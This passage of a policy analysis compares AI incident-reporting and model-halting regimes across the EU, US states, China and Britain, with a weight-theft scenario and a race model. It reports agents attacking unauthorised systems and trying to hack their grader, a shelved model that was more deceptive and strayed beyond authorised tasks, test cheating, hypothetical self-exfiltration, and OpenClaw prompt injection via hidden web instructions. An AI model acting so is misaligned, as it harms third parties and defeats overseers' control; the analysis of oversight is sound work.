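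A federal law could preserve the duty to report incidents or end it. Both states allow a developer to follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of the state's, though New York would still require a copy of each report. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating such a rule, the United States would have no such duty.

### A stolen model

A hypothetical theft shows how much the definitions matter. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, a company in San Francisco discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. The company trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, sells it in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice. The theft has not yet injured anyone.

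The company must tell the EU's AI Office by Saturday 6 February. It doesn't have to tell California or New York, because a theft counts as a critical safety incident there only if it leads to death or injury. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, since it applies only to critical safety incidents. The company would probably call the FBI, but no AI law requires it to. It would have to tell a British regulator, by Thursday 4 February, only if the intruder had also taken personal data that put people in Britain at risk.

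On 12 April the company learns that the thief used the model to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result. This discovery starts the reporting period in both states.

| Authority | Theft discovered on 1 February | Death discovered on 12 April |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | By 6 February | By 22 April |
| New York's new office | No duty | By 15 April |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No duty | By 27 April |
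| British government | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific duty |

California's government could learn of an AI model's theft in San Francisco eleven weeks later than the EU. It could have used those weeks to warn hospitals or help look for the stolen copy.

If the model copied itself out, the EU's Code would treat this like any other theft of weights. In California and New York, it could be a reportable incident even without an injury, provided that the model deceived its developer and materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to report it to New York by 4 February and to California by 16 February.

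If the intruder had stolen from a company in Hangzhou instead, the company would have to notify the provincial internet regulator by 1 p.m. on the first day, provided the theft counted as at least "significant". The theft of a leading model likely would, because the grading considers financial loss and national security. But a company that publishes its weights has little to steal except unreleased models. The Chinese rules provide for reports only to Chinese authorities, so whether the Chinese government would tell the US government depends on diplomacy.

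The EU's reporting rules may also miss incidents involving unreleased models. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, so a company might not have to report the theft of a model it was still developing, which is probably the one a thief would most want. American state law covers unreleased models better. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and New York will require the same.

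### Sorting reports and warning others

An authority that receives incident reports has to distinguish an isolated failure from the first sign of a wider problem. California gave this job to its emergency agency, which deals with wildfires and earthquakes but also runs a cybersecurity centre. New York will charge large developers for the running costs of its new office, so the office should be less exposed to budget cuts.

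China's standard sorts incidents into four levels by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Its example of the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level below. The scale suits harm that has already spread, but an incident in which a model is caught deceiving its developer might rank at the lowest level because it caused no business loss or public harm, even if it was an important warning.

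The American states are weakest at warning others. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit trade secrets. The California emergency agency's first public summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later. Both summaries will combine the incidents and leave out names. If a summary gave only the number of times developers lost control of a model, other developers couldn't learn from it how to prevent the same thing.

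Europe also keeps reports confidential. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. Hospitals and businesses would benefit only if an authority then chose to warn them.

Secrecy has some advantages. Companies report more freely if their competitors and customers can't read the reports, and a detailed account of a successful attack could teach others to repeat it. Software security specialists have a workable compromise. They publish both the flaw and its fix, often waiting until the fix is ready. An authority could do the same for AI without naming the company that reported the fault.

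### The OpenClaw warnings

China has shown that it can warn the public quickly. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a person's computer and accounts, became popular around the world in late January 2026. On 5 February, China's industry ministry warned through its database of software flaws that some versions had "relatively high security risks".

According to *AI Safety in China #26*, China's national cybersecurity emergency team warned in mid-March that hidden instructions in web pages could make the AI agent OpenClaw leak data, that the agent could misunderstand its users, and that some plug-ins were malicious. A week later the Ministry of State Security published guidance warning that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The ministry called the guidance the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", after the agent's lobster mascot. The manual's name drew more than a million views on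 the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times.

The emergency team then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide covering the agent from installation to removal, and an industry alliance began testing cloud providers' security. CAICT and two universities disclosed a flaw and supplied a patch. The case therefore reached, at least formally, the last step, a change in practice.

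The flaws in OpenClaw were mostly familiar software flaws, which China's cybersecurity agencies already knew how to handle. OpenClaw also came from abroad, so warning people about it didn't embarrass a Chinese developer. CAICT tends to leave names out of its test results, which suggests officials might be slower to warn the public about a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The agencies didn't need a developer to report anything, so the case is good evidence that China can issue warnings but little evidence of whether its companies report their own failures.

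### What the public databases count

Official reports are closed to the public, so researchers rely on databases built largely from news. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone, and editors check them. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of the Stanford AI Index. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. The European Commission wants its reporting rules to fit with the OECD's work.

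A recorded total depends on more than the number of incidents:

recorded incidents = N × p × q

The number of incidents in the database depends on how many happen, what share of them journalists or others make public, and what share of those the database picks up. Even if the same number happened in 2024 and 2025, the database's total would have risen by the same 55 percent if the share of all incidents it recorded had grown from 20 to 31 percent. More records can therefore mean that people have become better at noticing and reporting failures.

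Use of AI also grew, from 78 percent of surveyed organisations in 2024 to 88 percent in 2025, according to the same summary. Recorded incidents per organisation using AI would still have risen by about 38 percent. But many organisations also used AI for more tasks, so the risk in each task may not have risen.

Language distorts comparisons of incident counts between regions. Suppose the United States and China each have 1,000 incidents, and journalists in both countries report 30 percent of them. If a database picks up 80 percent of the English stories and 10 percent of the Chinese ones, it will record 240 American incidents and 30 Chinese ones. The United States would appear to have eight times as many incidents as China, even though the true numbers were equal. Censorship could widen the difference by lowering the share of incidents that Chinese journalists report. The language bias also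 makes Britain look worse than France or Germany.

The totals also depend on how a database assigns incidents to countries. If an American chatbot harms someone in Paris, one database might list the incident under the United States and another under France. The totals don't show how serious the incidents were, either. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images are a well-documented problem, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

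Companies could supply better figures, but they have become less open. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. One of the main gaps in disclosure was the effects of models after release.

### Changing practice

A report helps other developers most if it explains the cause of the incident. The EU's Code has the most demanding requirements for this. Signatories send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including what the model produced, what inputs it received and which safeguards failed. Signatories must also use the findings in their risk assessments. China's standard calls for conducting audits after an incident, sharing lessons and updating manuals.

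California requires much less: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. New York requires the same four items, but its office may write rules requiring more information after an incident. A report that omits the cause may not help another company avoid the same failure, even if it is filed promptly.

A fix also takes longer to reach the users of an open model. Each operator has to learn of the fault and replace or protect its own copy, so a Chinese developer that finds a fix still has to persuade thousands of strangers to install it.

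## Willingness and power to halt a model

Some faults are too dangerous to leave in place while a developer looks for a fix, so someone has to stop the model. A halt has four requirements:

- *A trigger:* a test result or event that calls for stopping.
- *Authority:* a person or body entitled to order the stop, even if the company loses money by it.
- *Enforcement:* the means to make the stop happen, such as control of the servers or the threat of a fine.
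- *A rule for resuming:* conditions for starting again.

Unless a developer sets a trigger for halting a model, its managers can argue over each bad result until launch day. It also needs a rule for resuming, because otherwise a halt may end when investors lose patience rather than when the model is safe.

The effect of a halt also depends on what is halted. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse, but staff can still use the model inside the company, where it can do harm if it deceives its developer. Stopping training keeps the company from creating a more capable model. Slowing a whole industry also keeps competitors from overtaking whoever stops, but it requires an agreement or a law.

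| Case | What stopped or changed | Trigger | Who decided | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training and research | Attack by its own agents; possible "Critical" cyber skill | Company | New security standards; more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Company | None; a later version replaced it |
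| Anthropic, November 2026 | Start of the next model's training | None | Company | Its own satisfaction with progress |
| US Commerce Department, June 2026 | Two Anthropic models already in use | No public standard | Government | No public standard |
| Zhipu, September 2026 | GLM-5.3's weights, released in stages | Unclear | Company | Unclear |
| Moonshot, October 2026 | Cyber skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unclear | Company | Not applicable |
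| Italy, 2023 | ChatGPT within Italy | Data leak and privacy concerns | Data protection authority | Published list of changes |

### OpenAI's training pause and shelved model

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack. The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.

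OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined the jobs one by one and let some resume under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

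The company had a second reason to stop. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack skill in its frontier safety framework. OpenAI had committed in that framework to pausing development at this level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which called this the company's first such pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its own post lists the incident as one of two developments that made the work more urgent.

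The August case is the best evidence that a written trigger can lead to a real stop. The rule for resuming was its weakest part. Research jobs had to meet specific standards, such as isolation from the internet, but the largest run needed only "more evidence of alignment", and OpenAI did not publish how much would be enough. OpenAI also did not need an outside body's agreement to resume. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

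OpenAI also created a standing procedure for much smaller halts. Automated monitors look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is the reverse of most launch decisions. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

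On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Reuters, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

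Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence of will than pausing for two weeks, because the company had already paid to train it. But OpenAI's customers didn't wait long for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November. The new model cheated in only 0.8 percent of Gray Swan's test runs. Without the same figure for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI had reduced the cheating.

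Liu reports that OpenAI again mentioned pausing internal training in a post on 18 November. OpenAI may have meant the August pause rather than a new one.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios, arguing that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others carried on.

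Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

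Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is smaller relative to the American lead over China. If that lead is six to nine months, six weeks is 15 to 23 percent of it, even if Chinese developers lose no time themselves. At Epoch AI's estimated pace of 14 index points a year, the frontier advances about 1.6 points in six weeks.

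Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. The company delayed without waiting for a worse one, which gave its staff time to repair their systems before running a more capable model on them. But a halt without a trigger depends entirely on the judgement of the people in charge, and Anthropic's leaders could as easily have decided to begin in November. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company would have been ready to start on time. METR, which agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, may be able to check some of this, but it can't order the company to wait.

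Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the announcement. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the proceeds of the offering at a record $81 billion. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the news, although many people expect shareholders to resist delays. One morning's price doesn't show how investors would react to a year-long delay.

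### Two models withdrawn by the government

On 10 June 2026, Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Dario Amodei had called in an essay for mandatory government testing of advanced models. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days.

Export controls let the department require a company to get a licence before supplying a technology to people in other countries, and in some cases to foreign citizens inside the United States. A company that sells access to a model over the internet often doesn't know its customers' nationalities, so a restriction on foreigners can force it to cut off everyone.

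The government therefore already has the authority to stop a model, and the penalties for breaking export law are severe enough to enforce an order to do so. But the export rules don't define in advance how dangerous a model must be to come off the market or how safe it must be to return. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. An analysis published by Lawfare in October called this arrangement a licensing system in practice.

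Such a broad power lets a government act quickly. If people began using a model to attack hospitals, a government that first had to pass a law would act far too late. But officials could also use it to punish a company they dislike, and a developer that can't tell what would get its model withdrawn doesn't know what to fix.

### Staged and weakened models in China

The Chinese cases are milder. Zhipu carried out security reviews and then released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Releasing an open model in stages gives the company a chance to find a fault and stop at each stage, but any trigger for halting has to work before the last one.

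Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Concordia AI's 29 October newsletter. It still released the model, so this was an alternative to halting it. Like Tencent's limits on Hy4's training data, the change should persist in copies of the weights but not withstand determined retraining.

Alibaba, as Thorbecke notes, has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, so it can still withdraw that version. DeepSeek's new policy also provides for withholding weights, but the company has not yet had to apply it publicly.

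Thorbecke does not report what prompted the decisions at Zhipu and Moonshot, or who made them. A decision prompted by a bad test result would show more capacity to halt a model than one made to reassure foreign customers. No public report describes a Chinese developer stopping a training run or shelving a finished flagship model for safety.

That absence may be due more to weaker models than to less willingness to halt them. In November, Concordia AI found DeepSeek's model less capable than the best models in all five dangerous areas it tested. OpenAI became concerned about Astra's cyberattack skills in August 2026. If Chinese developers are six to nine months behind in this area too, they should reach the same level between February and May 2027. What they do then will be much better evidence of their willingness to halt a model than anything they have done so far.

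### Europe's unused power

The European Union has the most complete legal procedure for halting a model, backed by the Commission's power to order a withdrawal and impose fines. A panel of independent scientists can trigger the procedure by alerting the AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Before issuing an order, the Commission can discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments instead.

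The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and there is no public sign that it has used them to restrict or withdraw a model. Four months is too short to show that it is reluctant to do so. The procedure may be slow in an emergency because each step gives the developer time to respond. The Act is also vague about how a withdrawn model could return to the market.

Europe's nearest precedent for halting a model comes from privacy law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a data leak, the lack of a legal basis for using the data in training, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority listed changes that would let the service return. OpenAI made enough of them, and ChatGPT returned four weeks after it was blocked.

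The halt was well designed, with a public reason and public conditions for ending it. But it concerned privacy rather than catastrophic risk, and it worked because OpenAI wanted Italian customers. When the authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek in January 2025, the Chinese company had already replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Italians could still download the weights of its models from elsewhere.

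Britain has no equivalent power over AI models, as the parliamentary committee pointed out in November. Britain's privacy regulator could act as Italy's did if a model misused personal data. If Google DeepMind trained a model dangerous for any other reason, the government would have to rely on persuasion, powers designed for other purposes, or a new law.

### Proposals to slow the whole industry

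In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories were concerned that AI would soon automate AI research and make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

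The distinction matters because many of those tools don't exist. To slow an industry, governments would need to know who is training which models and be able to check that nobody is cheating. The employees were asking for the means of enforcement first, so that governments could later decide what should trigger a slowdown.

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help with this, because some forms of coordination would otherwise raise legal problems. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly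 reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Ortutay reports that he also wants a law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would impose a pause on any company whose model met those conditions.

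*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf, who studies political communication, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Slowing down would help preserve its lead. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

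### How a speed limit would work

Amodei's most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Companies already do this to some extent. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

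Under his method, a company that trains a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the waiting period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which it describes as an experiment.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly short. He supposes that people would lose control after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days each time would postpone that point by 84 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days each time would postpone it by 360 to 540 days.

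Even these totals are too high, because researchers can go on using the previous model while they wait. Suppose the old model multiplies the speed of research by *a*, the new one would multiply it by *b*, and the waiting period is *w* days. The old model does *w* × *a* / *b* days' worth of the new model's work in that time, so the delay is

*w* × (1 − *a* / *b*)

If the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast and the new one would make it twice as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by only 1.4 days and a 90-day wait by nine. If the new model would instead make research twice as fast as the old one does, the delays are seven and 45 days. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when a new model is a big improvement, which is also when people most need time to study it.

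Extra time for testing may be the stronger argument for the rule, since evaluators could examine a model before it starts changing its successor's training. But 14 days is less than half the time the June executive order allows for government tests.

Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. The usual reply is that competitors would carry on and the most careful company would lose its influence. Which view is right depends mainly on how much the others would slow down, or how much pressure for regulation would follow, if a leading company stopped and explained why.

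### What the governments want

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes President Trump's terms for AI companies in September as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The accord he and six companies signed is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it gives no official the authority to slow anyone down.

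Three months earlier, however, Trump's administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. It appears willing to act against a particular product that worries its security officials, but not to slow the industry as a whole.

Thorbecke writes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats from AI as American fearmongering. Yet China's official account of the November meeting between Xi Jinping and Trump called for AI to stay "always under human control", and officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that self-improving AI will need international cooperation. Officials may fear loss of control and still distrust Americans who talk about it, because a slowdown proposed by the leading country could look like an attempt to keep its lead.

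European governments have concentrated on rules for individual models rather than the pace of the industry. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed strict duties for developers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France hoped at the time that Mistral would rival the American companies. The EU adopted binding duties anyway, but the Commission's later proposal to postpone the rules for high-risk uses suggests that concern about falling behind is still strong. A European slowdown would have little direct effect on the frontier unless it included Google DeepMind.

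### Public opinion

Voters in the United States and Britain appear more willing than their governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, and only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development. In a YouGov poll from January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI, 60 percent of British adults supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 87 percent supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release.

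Campaign groups paid for both surveys and chose the topics. People who agree with a ban in a poll may not care enough to base their vote on it. The headline results also come from questions that left out drawbacks such as losing the lead to China, and support might fall if these were included.

Chinese attitudes are harder to compare, because international surveys have mostly asked about AI products rather than a pause. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans and 36 percent of Dutch respondents. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the population, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. The figures suggest that the Chinese public puts less pressure on its government to slow AI down, but they don't show how many people would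 support a halt, since someone can like today's chatbots and still want to stop a more dangerous model.

### Could China stop its industry more easily?

Many people in AI assume that the United States can't slow down because China won't. Thompson found in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that those who made this argument to him often admitted knowing little about China. Others claim nearly the opposite, that China could stop its AI industry more easily than a democracy could because its government can simply give the order.

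China's government has great power over private companies. In November 2020 it halted a share sale by Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. Regulators can already block a chatbot's public release or suspend a chatbot that breaks the rules. A Chinese company would find it much harder than an American one to challenge such an order in court or in the press.

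Stopping a whole industry is harder than stopping one company. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which uses large numbers of specialised computers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of global mining fell to zero that summer but was back to about a fifth by January 2022, apparently because miners were operating in secret. Training a frontier model should be easier to detect, since it needs thousands of advanced chips working together, and China has far fewer of these than the United States. Smaller projects, such as retraining an open model to remove its safeguards, would be as hard to find as the miners.

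Officials also need to know when to order a halt. China's mandatory review doesn't cover models in training. It also focuses on content, so a regulator could approve a chatbot that answers questions about Xi Jinping correctly without learning that its underlying model can plan a cyberattack. Tests by CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory might reveal the danger, but their results don't automatically trigger a halt.

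Employees are another source of warnings. More than a thousand people in the industry signed the July statement, and former staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly criticised both companies. Public warnings make a serious problem harder to hide, although an American president may not listen to them. A Chinese engineer who sees the same problem has fewer safe ways to raise it outside the company, so officials may depend more on what managers choose to report.

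China's willingness to halt a model is also uncertain. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, and that it is the technology China's leaders care about most. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. If they expect others to solve these problems, they have less reason to stop and solve them themselves. Thorbecke, however, argues that a government so concerned with control has little incentive to tolerate machines that might escape it.

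The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market without a new law or a long court case, which is also evidence that democracies can stop a model. China is probably still better placed to stop a company that resists for months, because its leaders face weaker courts and no competitive elections. But it hasn't yet publicly stopped a model because of a catastrophic risk. If China ordered a company to stop a training run because the model had failed a test for deception or weapons knowledge, that would be the strongest evidence that it has the knowledge and the will, as well as the power.

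## How one side's safety effort changes the other's

A developer or government deciding how much safety work to do has to consider its rivals. Spending longer testing a model may let a rival overtake it, but publishing a good test may make the rival's models safer too. A side-by-side comparison of safety capacity leaves out both effects.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

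A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety, so a team gains little by cutting corners when *µ* is large.

In a Nash equilibrium, each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and the extra risk in those races lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

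The teams choose differently if they know more. In the table, *x* is the winner's capability, *Δ* is its lead over the second-best team, and *k* is *en* − *e* + 1. Safety can't exceed 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ* / (*en*) | 1 − *µ* / (*en*), or 0 if *µ* ≥ *en* |
| Its own capability | *x* / *k* | 1 − *nµ* / ((*n* + 1)*k*), or *k*ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) if *µ* ≥ *k* |
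| Every team's capability | *Δ* / *e* | 1 − *µ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) if *µ* ≥ *e* |

In an example where *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent chance of disaster. If both know both capabilities, the stronger team needs only enough speed to stay ahead of a rival that takes no precautions, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

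The formulas average over every possible pair of capabilities, and they give these results for different kinds of race:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | *µ* | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing a rival's capability can therefore raise the danger, because a leader with a close rival has a reason to cut corners. But in the third row, where capability matters less and enmity is moderate, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it.

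### Where the real contest differs

The model ends when one team wins, but real companies release new AI systems every few months. A company that falls behind can catch up, and everyone can learn from a small accident before a large one happens. The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but the tenth-best developer's AI can do great harm too, especially if its weights are open. Preventing a disaster therefore takes more than a careful leader.

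In the model, safety work always slows a team down. Some real safety work speeds a team up, because customers will pay for an agent that reliably does what they ask. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, while real developers have to guess. Developers who underestimate the danger will take fewer precautions and so be more likely to win, which is a source of risk the model leaves out.

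The nearest rival of a leading American company is usually another American company. In the formula *Δ*/*e*, *Δ* is the lead over the second-best team and *e* is enmity, so a wider American lead over China may do little to make the leader more careful. Measures that widen the lead over China, such as controls on chip exports, could also raise enmity. If *Δ* and *e* both grew by a fifth, the leader's safety wouldn't change.

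Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information concerns what teams know about each other's capability. They did not study what happens when teams are wrong about each other's precautions. If American and Chinese officials each believe the other side is taking none, learning the truth could reduce the pressure to cut corners. The finding is therefore a reason to be careful about revealing how strong an unreleased AI model is, but not to hide how a company tests it.

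### Does safety cost the lead?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the burden of safety rules is too small to make America lose. Opponents of AI regulation often argue that such rules would. He considers laws like California's and New York's, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic capabilities and report serious problems.

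Alexander estimates that a company could do the required testing for $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for rules that campaigners may seek next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America could otherwise train a model ten times as big as China's best, the combined 2 percent would reduce that to 9.8 times.

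His figures can also be converted into time. He thinks a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If *T* is the length of that lead, raising the cost of training by a fraction *r* costs

*T* × log₁₀(1 + *r*)

A 2 percent increase therefore means a delay of three to six days. Alexander says he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and a 10 percent increase would mean a delay of 15 to 30 days. He thinks chip exports matter far more. According to projections he cites, approving the chip sales to China then under discussion would have cut America's advantage in new computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold.

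He also argues that safety rules might help America compete. Rules on protecting a model's weights make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

The strongest reply to Alexander is that acting on a bad test result can take much longer than the testing itself. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is roughly seven to fourteen times as long as the three to six days implied by his 2 percent figure. A handful of such delays could use up a lead of six to nine months, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American laboratories must stay ahead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers already use.

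That reply is a serious objection to long or repeated halts, but a weak one to the laws Alexander discusses, which don't require a halt. It also leaves out the time lost to accidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked other companies' systems. Chinese developers who learn from American models would also probably slow down somewhat during an American delay. Testing and disclosure are a manageable burden on any of these estimates, while the burden of holding back a model depends on how long the delay lasts and whether rivals keep going.

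### Benefits and dangers that cross borders

Published safety research helps rivals as well as the country that paid for it. Neo Research, for example, used a test developed by Anthropic to find out how often Chinese models recognise that they are being tested. Each country pays the full cost of its research but gets only part of the benefit, so each may do too little. A follower may also wait for the leader's methods, as some Chinese developers appear to do. Waiting saves money, but the follower gets its safeguards late and may not use them at all.

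Someone in Europe can download an open Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital. If an American company withholds a model capable of such an attack, it protects the hospital only until an open model with the same capabilities is released. The delay helps much more if hospitals and software companies use the time to fix security flaws in their systems.

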